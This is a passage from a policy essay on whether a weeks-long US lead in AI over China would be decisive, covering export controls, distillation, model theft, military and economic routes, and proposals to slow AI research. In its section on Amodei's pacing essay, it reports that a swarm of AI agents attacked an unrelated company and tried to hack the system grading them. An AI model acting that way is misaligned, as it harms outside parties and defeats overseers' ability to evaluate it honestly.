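That forecast for 2027 came before 15 November, when BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, released restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

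Parrack's other main objection to his own argument is that these controls might fail. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, estimates how much difference they make. In its looser scenario, Chinese companies may rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In its stricter one, the United States enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences it has granted for Nvidia's H200, a fairly advanced chip. The table gives American compute as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use.

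| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

By 2030, Chinese chipmaking could matter as much as American policy. If takeoff begins in 2027, the compute multiples of 7 and 12 are more relevant. If each country put all its compute into a single project, then by the square-root rule American research would be 2.6 times as fast as Chinese research under looser controls and 3.5 times as fast under stricter ones. Work that took the American project six weeks would take the Chinese one about 16 weeks under looser controls and 21 under stricter ones. The stricter controls would add about five weeks to the lag, which is more than the whole lead in many versions of the argument that a few weeks would be decisive.

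Some controls work much faster than others. A cloud provider can cut off a customer in a day, but chips that China already owns will keep running, and a ban on chipmaking equipment takes years to have its full effect. A government that waited until an intelligence explosion had begun could do little more than reduce how much compute China rents.

Opponents of strict controls argue that the controls will push China to build its own industry sooner. That may be true over ten years, but in the short term Huawei already has more Chinese customers than it can supply, so losing more foreign chips can't increase demand for its products much. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its two scenarios, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers are divided.

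### Copying what the leader knows

A follower can learn how the leader did something from papers, products, conversations and former employees. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Several labs also released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek may have trained its model, R1, with about a tenth of o1's compute.

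Epoch AI doubts that this kind of copying could make up for having a tenth of the compute, which is roughly what China's smaller AI companies have. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Even if those companies understood a new method on the day the leader released it, they might need three months to train a model with it. They still use much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't let them skip much of the research.

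American companies can also learn from Chinese ones by reading their papers and downloading their open-weight models, while the best American models stay closed. A shortage of chips has pushed DeepSeek and others to find more efficient methods, but Epoch AI notes that some of the biggest improvements, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, help more when a company has more compute. A lab with more chips may therefore gain more from a shared idea than the lab that discovered it.

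Staff movement probably favours the United States. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Wang adds in Freedom Frequency that these researchers also come for the chips, since they can get more done with more compute. Some return to China and take what they know with them. But someone who changes jobs and moves to another country is unlikely to help a follower within weeks, unless they bring one crucial idea.

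tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese progress into what China could do alone and what it gets from the United States. They put smuggled chips, distillation, spying, returning researchers and the use of American models for research in the second group. The distinction matters because what China takes from American labs can only be as good as what those labs have. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal.

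### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation is the most effective form of copying that doesn't require breaking into anything. DeepSeek tested it by using R1 to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In figures that Epoch AI reproduces, R1 scored 97% on a mathematics test and 72% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. The largest of the smaller models came close, with 94% and 62%. The smallest scored 84% and 34%, so a model can be too small for distillation to transfer the larger model's knowledge.

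Epoch AI guesses that distillation can let a company reach nearly the same ability across a wide range of tasks with several times less compute. It doubts the reduction is as large as tenfold, and it calls the evidence patchy. Models trained this way may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. To learn to reason through long tasks, a model usually needs a lot of practice of its own, which takes chips.

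Cutting the compute used for training doesn't speed up research by the same proportion. Suppose a Chinese lab uses 30% of its compute to train its main model and 70% for experiments, and distillation cuts the training compute by two thirds. The lab can then use 90% for experiments, which by the square-root rule makes its research about 13% faster. Distillation would bring the lab's model much closer to the American one but do little to help the lab advance on its own.

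American officials think distillation has helped Chinese companies a lot. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The usual complaint is about the false accounts and intermediaries the companies allegedly used to get around restrictions on who may use the models. Distillation itself is common, and American labs use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

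The most detailed figures on distillation come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, a think tank that studies technological competition, collects them. Anthropic attributed at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The counts cover different periods, and nobody outside the company has verified them.

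Moonshot makes the best Chinese model, but it accounts for about an eighth as many exchanges as Alibaba, and DeepSeek accounts for far fewer. This suggests that distillation isn't the main reason for Chinese progress, but the evidence is weak. The companies may also have used other American models, and a small number of well-chosen questions could be more useful than millions of ordinary ones. SCSP itself accepts that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of good Chinese engineering.

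Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), found the same disagreement among people closer to the subject. An unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Chris McGuire told CFR that companies can use distillation to get a significant part of the training process, but not all of it, at almost no cost, and that the best response is to make the rest harder by cutting off their compute.

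Distillation can also be too slow to close a gap of a few weeks. It can start quickly. SCSP reports that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. But the follower still has to collect the model's answers, train on them and test the result. If the leader produces a better model every few weeks, the follower will finish learning from one after the leader has replaced it.

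### Stealing the model

A follower that steals the leader's model doesn't have to train its own. If the model can do AI research, the follower can use it as soon as it has enough chips to run it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another country could take most of it overnight, and he says the leading labs are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the theft of an automated researcher would come at the worst possible time, because it would remove the lead the United States might need to slow down safely.

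A thief with fewer chips would soon start to fall behind again. If an American lab did research 1.9 times as fast as the thief who stole its model, it would be three weeks ahead again after a little over three weeks. In *AI 2027*, theft cuts China's lag from six months to two, but the lag then grows again because China is short of compute.

The leader recovers from a theft only if the follower can't steal the next model too. A spy who could deliver each new model within days would make the lead almost worthless, however many chips the leader had. Theft would also do more lasting damage between two companies with equal compute, because the victim couldn't pull ahead again by doing research faster.

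Stolen research methods could be nearly as useful as a stolen model. They take longer to put into practice, but the follower learns from them how to build both the current model and the next one. A model that is good at AI research might work out many of those methods, which makes it more valuable to a thief than any earlier model.

### Selling the best model or keeping it

The leader can make distillation harder by not releasing its best model. This would also stop competitors from using that model for their own research, the route Whitfill described. In July, after Kimi K3 came out, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) listed how tightly to control access to the best American models as one of the main questions facing the US government.

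Each week that the leader keeps a new model to itself adds a week to the follower's lag, as long as the follower has no faster way to catch up than distilling the model once it is on sale. Suppose distilling takes two months. The follower then matches the model two months after it is ready if the leader sells it immediately, or three and a half months after if the leader waits six weeks.

Over a longer period, secrecy could weaken the leader's advantage in chips. American companies can buy so much compute partly because they and their investors expect customers to pay for it. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend this year. American companies would find it harder to sustain that spending if they stopped selling their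 best product.

A company can also sell only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That brings in some money, and a smaller group is easier to monitor for signs of distillation. But a rival might still get access through any of those customers.

None of this protects against theft, and secrecy makes theft more rewarding. If the leader sells each model immediately, a thief gains only the two months it would have taken to distil the latest one. If the leader holds a model back for six weeks, a thief who takes it on the last day before release still gains those two months and, unlike a distiller, may also get the leader's next model. A lab that plans to withhold its best models therefore needs better security than one that sells them.

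## Whether better AI would turn into power over rivals in time

Even if the leader keeps its best model to itself and nobody steals it, the leader still has to use the model to do something its rival can neither match nor undo. The lag roughly determines how long it has to do this, which might be three weeks, seven months (China's average lag), or a year or more if export controls work well.

Some ways of turning AI into power are much faster than others. A cyberattack requires little more than computers, while building a new missile requires a factory. The table gives rough judgements of what a leader could achieve by each route before the follower had equally good AI.

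| Route | Work left once the AI exists | In three weeks | In seven months | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Finding flaws and getting into the right systems | Serious damage, mostly temporary | Deeper access to more systems | Much the same, as defences also improve |
| Planning and targeting | Connecting the AI to military data, testing it, training staff | Updates to systems already in use | New software for existing weapons | Use across much of the armed forces |
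| New weapons | Testing designs, building factories, training units | Designs | Prototypes and modified weapons | Simple weapons, such as drones, in useful numbers |
| Economic growth | Building robots, factories and power plants | Almost none | Some, mostly in software and services | Faster growth, but probably not dominance |

### Attacks through computer networks

Hacking is the most likely way for a lead of weeks to give one country power over its rival. Claude Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix many bugs that an attacker with sole access to the model could have exploited. Anthropic quoted a Chinese security analyst who compared China's position to sharpening swords while the other side sets up a Gatling gun.

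But after finding flaws, the attacker still has to get into the particular systems that matter, work out what they control and stay hidden until the right moment.

scaling01's forecast implies that the United States will have led in finding software flaws for about ten months before a Chinese company matches Mythos Preview. So far, the lead has given Washington no visible power over Beijing. This suggests that being better at finding flaws doesn't turn into power by itself, but the evidence is weak because governments keep their hacking secret and Anthropic gave the model to partners who used it for defence.

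The political scientist James Fearon argues that a cyberattack that shut down an enemy's military communications would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

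Fearon worries most about a country that can find every intruder in its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications and sensors. He thinks this could greatly strengthen the country's conventional forces for a short time, though he doesn't know whether such a case is realistic. To use this advantage, those forces would have to be ready to move within the same few weeks, so a short lead in hacking would be worth most to a country that had already prepared for war.

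If both sides had such tools, they might become more cautious. A commander whose equipment failed couldn't tell whether the cause was an ordinary fault or an enemy attack, and would be less confident about any complicated operation.

### How quickly armies can use better AI

Anthropic says that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years", and gives autonomous targeting, finding software vulnerabilities and coordinating drone swarms as examples. It adds that China's army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating uncrewed vehicles.

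All of these examples are software, and an army needs drones for the software to control. If it already has the drones, the radio links and a way of updating them, installing a better model could well take only weeks.

Even software takes time to test. NATO commanders use an AI system called Maven to follow events and make decisions faster. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), Maven reached full operational capability in August 2026 after extensive testing across NATO's operational command. A country fighting for survival would skip some tests, but its new software might then fail in battle or pick the wrong targets.

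New weapons take much longer. In Fearon's example, an AI has brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work, but people still have to turn those ideas into factories and production processes. That involves a thousand small decisions, and the armed forces have to make thousands more before they can use the drones. The people making these decisions often want different things and don't share all they know. The armed forces also have to get the drones to the front, along with batteries, spare parts and repair crews.

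Suppose getting from a design to a working military force normally takes 18 months. To finish within a three-week lead, the leader would have to complete the whole process about 26 times as fast. AI might speed up the design work by that much, but building a factory also takes machines, materials and construction workers.

The time it takes to build weapons delays the leader's advantage but doesn't remove it. If both countries take 18 months, the leader gets its weapons three weeks before the follower gets similar ones. But for almost all of those 18 months, the follower has AI as good as the AI that designed the leader's weapons, and can use it to prepare a defence.

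The follower might also build faster. If it needed only 12 months to build its weapons, it would have them more than five months before the leader did, despite starting three weeks later. Fearon suspects that whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient will gain the most militarily. He thinks doing so depends more on how well a society and its government work than on the AI. China's large manufacturing base could help it a lot.

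Early adopters can still gain an advantage. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. If China got much better AI targeting first, it might be able to disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could make its missiles harder to hit by moving them around or putting them on submarines, but that would take time. A lead of a few weeks could matter if the two sides were already about to fight.

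Fearon guesses that once both sides had such AI, it would mostly help the defender, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where sensors can find them.

### What it would take to defeat nuclear deterrence

Even a country that won a local war this way might not dominate a rival with nuclear weapons, because the rival could destroy its cities without first defeating its army. Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it can't safely invade North Korea or make it give up its nuclear weapons.

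He compares a war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. With nuclear weapons, the conflict is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A country with much better AI might therefore still be unable to make its rival give up something vital.

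To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Situational Awareness describes the military advantage from superintelligence as "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make both the strike and the defence possible, but Fearon thinks neither is likely.

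A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. If there were 300 targets and each attack had an independent 99% chance of success, all 300 would succeed only about 5% of the time. Even with a 99.9% chance for each attack, at least one target would survive about a quarter of the time. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so the leader couldn't know whether its estimates were right. The rival could also add decoys. Fearon cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data to find the real weapons may be too hard for any computer.

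A perfect defence would be harder still, because it would have to stop every way of delivering a bomb. Some missiles can change course unpredictably. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A country might also smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

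The leader would need much less of this hardware if it could hack the rival's command system. But Fearon notes that these systems are already partly cut off from outside networks, and a threatened country could isolate them further or use printed codes. The leader would also have to destroy the weapons before the rival restored control.

Few of these plans could be carried out within a lead of weeks. Finding submarines would probably require new sensors across large areas of ocean, and a missile shield would require many interceptors. Meanwhile, the rival could send more submarines to sea and move its mobile launchers. Its more elaborate countermeasures would take longer, but the leader would also need longer to deploy its sensors and interceptors.

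Fearon acknowledges that he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he considers such powers fanciful. He says only that nuclear war might not then be among the worst problems. Some of his other judgements are also openly guesses, and nobody can list everything a superintelligence might discover. These are reasons to be uncertain about the strongest possible AI, but they don't show that a few weeks would be enough time to use it.

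The other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues worry more about what governments might believe. Karl Mueller points out that leaders who feared a disarming strike might attack to prevent it, even if the strike was impossible, and Miles Brundage gives a similar warning. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a threatened rival to turn to sabotage. A lead of a few weeks could therefore provoke a war even if it was too short for the leading country to win.

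The contributors disagree about whether faster progress would make this danger worse. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk comes from a long period in which countries can't tell what their rivals' AI can do, so a faster, more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which would be hard to get from a leader trying to protect a three-week lead.

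### From software to chips to factories

The follower's position also depends on which kinds of work AI has taken over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops, each with a different delay. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which can train and run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, as well as the factories that make them and the mines that supply the materials.

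The loops would probably start in that order and then run together. The table shows what each would add.

| Loops running | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the US |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to produce new chips | About 75% | Also countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
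| All three | Years to build chip factories | About 90% | Countries with a strong industrial base, perhaps including China and the Gulf states |

The percentages are rough guesses that leave out obstacles such as regulation or war. The delays might shrink as AI improves. Some software changes, such as fine-tuning an existing model, already take much less than three months.

The software loop would concentrate power because it needs only chips and code that a few companies already have, so one of them could run it without help from foreign manufacturers. The full set of loops requires robots, raw materials, electricity and factories. Many countries own some of these, and they could refuse to cooperate or demand a share of the gains.

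Software is therefore the loop in which a lead of weeks is most likely to matter, but it doesn't produce drones or missile interceptors. Forethought estimates that better software could make a given set of chips as useful as a trillion times as many chips. Better chip designs could multiply this by another million, and more chip production on Earth by another 100,000. Measured in factors of ten, almost half of this progress depends on new hardware. A leader that completed the software explosion alone would still need other people's factories to make that hardware.

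Forethought also thinks it fairly plausible that a rapid software explosion would slow down after about a thousandfold gain, with slower hardware explosions coming later. In that case, the follower could catch up in software while both countries were still building factories.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson of Forethought considers whether the leader could dominate without attacking anyone, by producing almost everything the world makes. His argument, which he calls speculative, relies on growth accelerating once AI and robots do all the work, so that an early lead in output keeps getting bigger.

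The first is trade. If the United States had 25% of world output, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it together. The leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, or belong to a group of countries that does. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would give the United States about 70%.

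The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, can't produce advanced chips without foreign machines and materials. Davidson replies that a country growing extremely fast might cut off trade and accept a large temporary loss. It could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

He finds the third objection, that other countries would copy the leader's technology, much harder to answer. An American company with superintelligent AI would still need workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are in other countries. It might make the most money by having its AI teach workers at a German factory to build advanced robots. The robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making some very profitable sales.

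The last objection is that the winning countries might fear being excluded next. If 51 of 100 equal economies could leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the group together, and a single country wouldn't have this problem.

He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chips. Together they already produce more than half of world output, so their advantage would come mainly from the size of their economies, and a few weeks' lag would make little difference.

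A country that relied on its lead in AI would have much less time. Davidson points out that once a software explosion ends, followers will soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If industrial growth still has years to go, they can use that AI to catch up. The leader therefore has to build a dominant economy before it loses its advantage in software.

A country with 25% of world output would have to triple its output to match everyone else's, even if the others didn't grow at all. To do that in three weeks, its economy would have to double about every 13 days. With a seven-month lead, the doubling time would be about four and a half months. Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. Davidson thinks they may eventually double in weeks, but the leader would need that growth almost as soon as its software improved.

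A leader might make a temporary advantage permanent by taking control of resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have a vastly larger economy than any other. But this would require enormous construction projects in space, and Davidson doesn't settle whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources there.

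Sytsma's simulations are less reassuring for followers. Economies converged in about 20% of runs, whether the head start was 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. A longer head start mostly made the eventual gap larger. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a 24-month one.

These figures aren't forecasts. Sytsma chose a wide range for how strongly a technology gap widens itself, and the gap does widen itself across about five eighths of that range. Many runs therefore assume the feedback that the leader needs. The shortest head start in the runs is also about four times as long as three weeks.

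The simulations show that a small lead could matter a great deal after many years of compounding. Even in the runs with a self-widening technology gap, the 100-fold income gap took about ten years on average to develop. That would give a rival considerable time to respond, though Sytsma finds that responding late is less effective. He tested a strong set of restrictions on the leader's research and hardware, starting when the leader's income was already five times the follower's. They prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of runs without a self-widening technology gap, but in only about 12% of runs with one.

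### Preparing for both possibilities

A government has to act before it knows whether a lead would be decisive. RAND advises the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, a strategy called "Freedom of Action" that Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. One of the five uncertainties behind the strategy is whether one country can gain a decisive advantage. The others are how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits, whether people can live safely alongside it, whether countries can agree to restrain it, and whether they can suppress one another's projects.

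RAND describes seven possible strategies, including a verified worldwide halt to AI development above certain thresholds, joint development of superintelligence by the United States, China and other countries, and hardened settlements where some people might survive if everything else failed. In another strategy, the United States leads AI development and suppresses its rivals. That might make sense if it could win a decisive advantage and keep it, but if no country can gain such an advantage, none can use AI to dictate terms to the others.

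RAND recommends four kinds of preparation that would be useful for several of these strategies:

- investing in AI safety and helping society to adjust to AI
- learning to monitor AI systems at home and abroad, and to verify agreements about them
- reforming the military and other security institutions
- giving citizens, companies and officials better information and emergency plans

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also written for RAND, makes a related proposal. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

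Keeping options open is sensible when so much is unknown, but it postpones the hardest choice. Switching from competing with China to cooperating with it would take months or years of negotiation, and a fast takeoff might not leave enough time. Emergency plans are more useful if they specify what evidence would trigger a change of strategy.

Resilience is a safer investment because it helps whether or not a short lead could be decisive. Protection against hacking is especially valuable, since hacking is the most likely way to turn a lead into power over a rival within weeks. Most of this work has to be done in advance, because a country can't replace old software in its power stations, hospitals and military bases within weeks of learning that a rival has a better model.

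## What slowing down would cost in weeks of lead

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, called for slower AI research. The usual objection is that the United States would lose its lead over China. Any slowdown would use up some of that lead, so a few weeks matter in this dispute even if they would never decide a war.

### Amodei's three steps and a waiting period

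In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

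He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believed that if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments because some coordination is legally difficult. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while the United States kept its export controls.

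The November essay added a waiting period. A company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The company could continue doing research with its older models.

The proposal as worded restricts research but not sales. If a company sold its new model during the waiting period, a Chinese competitor that got access could use it for research before the company that built it was allowed to. A waiting period would therefore need matching limits on who can use the model.

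Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to the pressure on companies to keep up in the race. Amodei says the wait may get longer.

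Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One skeptical commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and was moving to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice.

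### How much delay this would cause

Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long these measures would delay two milestones: the SAR, which would fully automate AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which could do nearly all white-collar work. The table's last column compares the longest delay in each row with a US lead of six months, roughly what recent estimates suggest.

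| Measure | Delay to a SAR | Delay to a TED-AI | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 15% |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 58 to 83% |

The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this modeled estimate is slightly low. The rest of Anthropic's research would continue, and the model it starts training in January could use whatever the company has learned by then. Outsiders who see the next release arrive six weeks late might conclude that Anthropic lost six weeks of its lead, when it lost much less.

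A waiting period uses up more of a lead because it repeats with each new model. Suppose each new model speeds up research by 50%. During a 14-day wait, a company using its older model does work it could have done with the new one in just over nine days, so it loses almost five days. After six such models, it has lost four weeks.

These estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and the model that produced them failed to predict how much research would speed up in 2026. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer waiting period would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid some of the delay by improving its models in many small steps.

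At the top of the range, a 90-day wait would leave the United States about a month ahead of China when a TED-AI arrived. A safety law could thus create the kind of close race in which people worry about a lag of a few weeks. The 14-day wait would leave the United States about five months ahead, but Anthropic could easily lose its place among American companies, which are often only weeks apart.

Subtracting the delay from the lead probably overstates the loss, because slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. But estimates of the lead differ by several months, which makes it hard for a government to be confident that a five-month delay would still leave a one-month lead.

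The amount of progress lost to a delay also depends on when it happens. If AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its normal pace, a month of lead equals about seven weeks of normal progress. At ten times the normal pace, it equals ten months. Slowing down early therefore sacrifices less progress, but safety researchers would most like extra time later, when they can study the models that are actually dangerous.

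### Whether slowing down at home is enough

Lifland thinks Amodei expects too much from a domestic slowdown. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says little in the November essay about international agreements. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks the United States could manage without one, though Amodei doesn't say so. The AI Futures Project doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make a superintelligence safe, even with AI helping them. It thinks the work would take many more years than the American lead allows.

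Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he puts the US lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A domestic slowdown could provide the time he wants only if China also slowed down or the United States lengthened its lead.

Amodei proposes ways to lengthen the lead, and he asks Congress to pass three bills for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection that China would catch up by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with this answer, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

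The AI Futures Project would go much further. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China raced anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

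They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland accepts that power but would prefer a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap avoids the need to judge how dangerous a particular model is, which is difficult and likely to cause disputes.

### Why companies don't slow down by themselves

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk. Gan (2026) builds an economic model of this problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan defines takeoff as the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, takeoff lasts 18 months when three labs race and 69 months under the common rule that best serves their joint interests.

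Each lab divides its compute between customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. Its capability, *F*, grows according to

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)<sup>1/2</sup>

where *K* is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. The term φ(*F*) says how much the AI itself helps, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff. The power of 1/2 is the square-root rule for compute again.

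In this model, a lab that halves its research share from 50% to 25% lengthens takeoff by only four months, from 18 to 22, because it reaches the later stages with more chips. To lengthen takeoff by six months, and so use up a six-month lead, it would have to cut the share to about 19%.

The danger comes partly from using powerful AI and partly from training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research steadily reduces both, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about a third of what it would have been. Gan assumes that a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe and that three quarters of the danger falls in the takeoff's last three months.

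One more month of delay therefore makes everyone safer, but a racing lab slows down only if the gain in safety is large enough to pay for what it loses. Gan calls the required gain a hurdle. For a common rule, it is just the monthly discount rate, *r*, which reflects the cost of waiting for profits. For each of *N* racing labs, it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner. With three labs, the hurdle is 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule.

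Having more labs raises both parts of the hurdle. A catastrophe destroys the whole industry, so each lab bears a smaller share of the losses from the danger it creates. Each lab also has more rivals to take customers from. The table shows how the outcome changes with the number of labs.

| Labs | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
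| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three, common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75%, from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose the value of κ that would make three labs race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, and what a rule might change if competition were that strong. The finding that labs race more when there are more of them depends on assuming that the industry's total danger at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. If each additional lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more join, but the total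 danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

In the model, a lead of a few weeks hardly affects who wins. A lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the market, but by the same formula a lab three weeks ahead has only about a 34.5% chance, compared with 33.3% if all three were level. Labs can still race hard for such small leads, because they bear so little of the added danger that even a slight improvement in their odds is worth it to them.

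Gan's model gives little reason to expect Anthropic's 14-day wait to slow its rivals. With the model's central numbers, rivals don't slow down at all in response to a small slowdown by one lab, and they only partly match a large one. A voluntary promise to follow the common rule wouldn't hold either, because each lab would gain by breaking it. The wait could still help in ways the model leaves out, such as by showing regulators that the method is practical.

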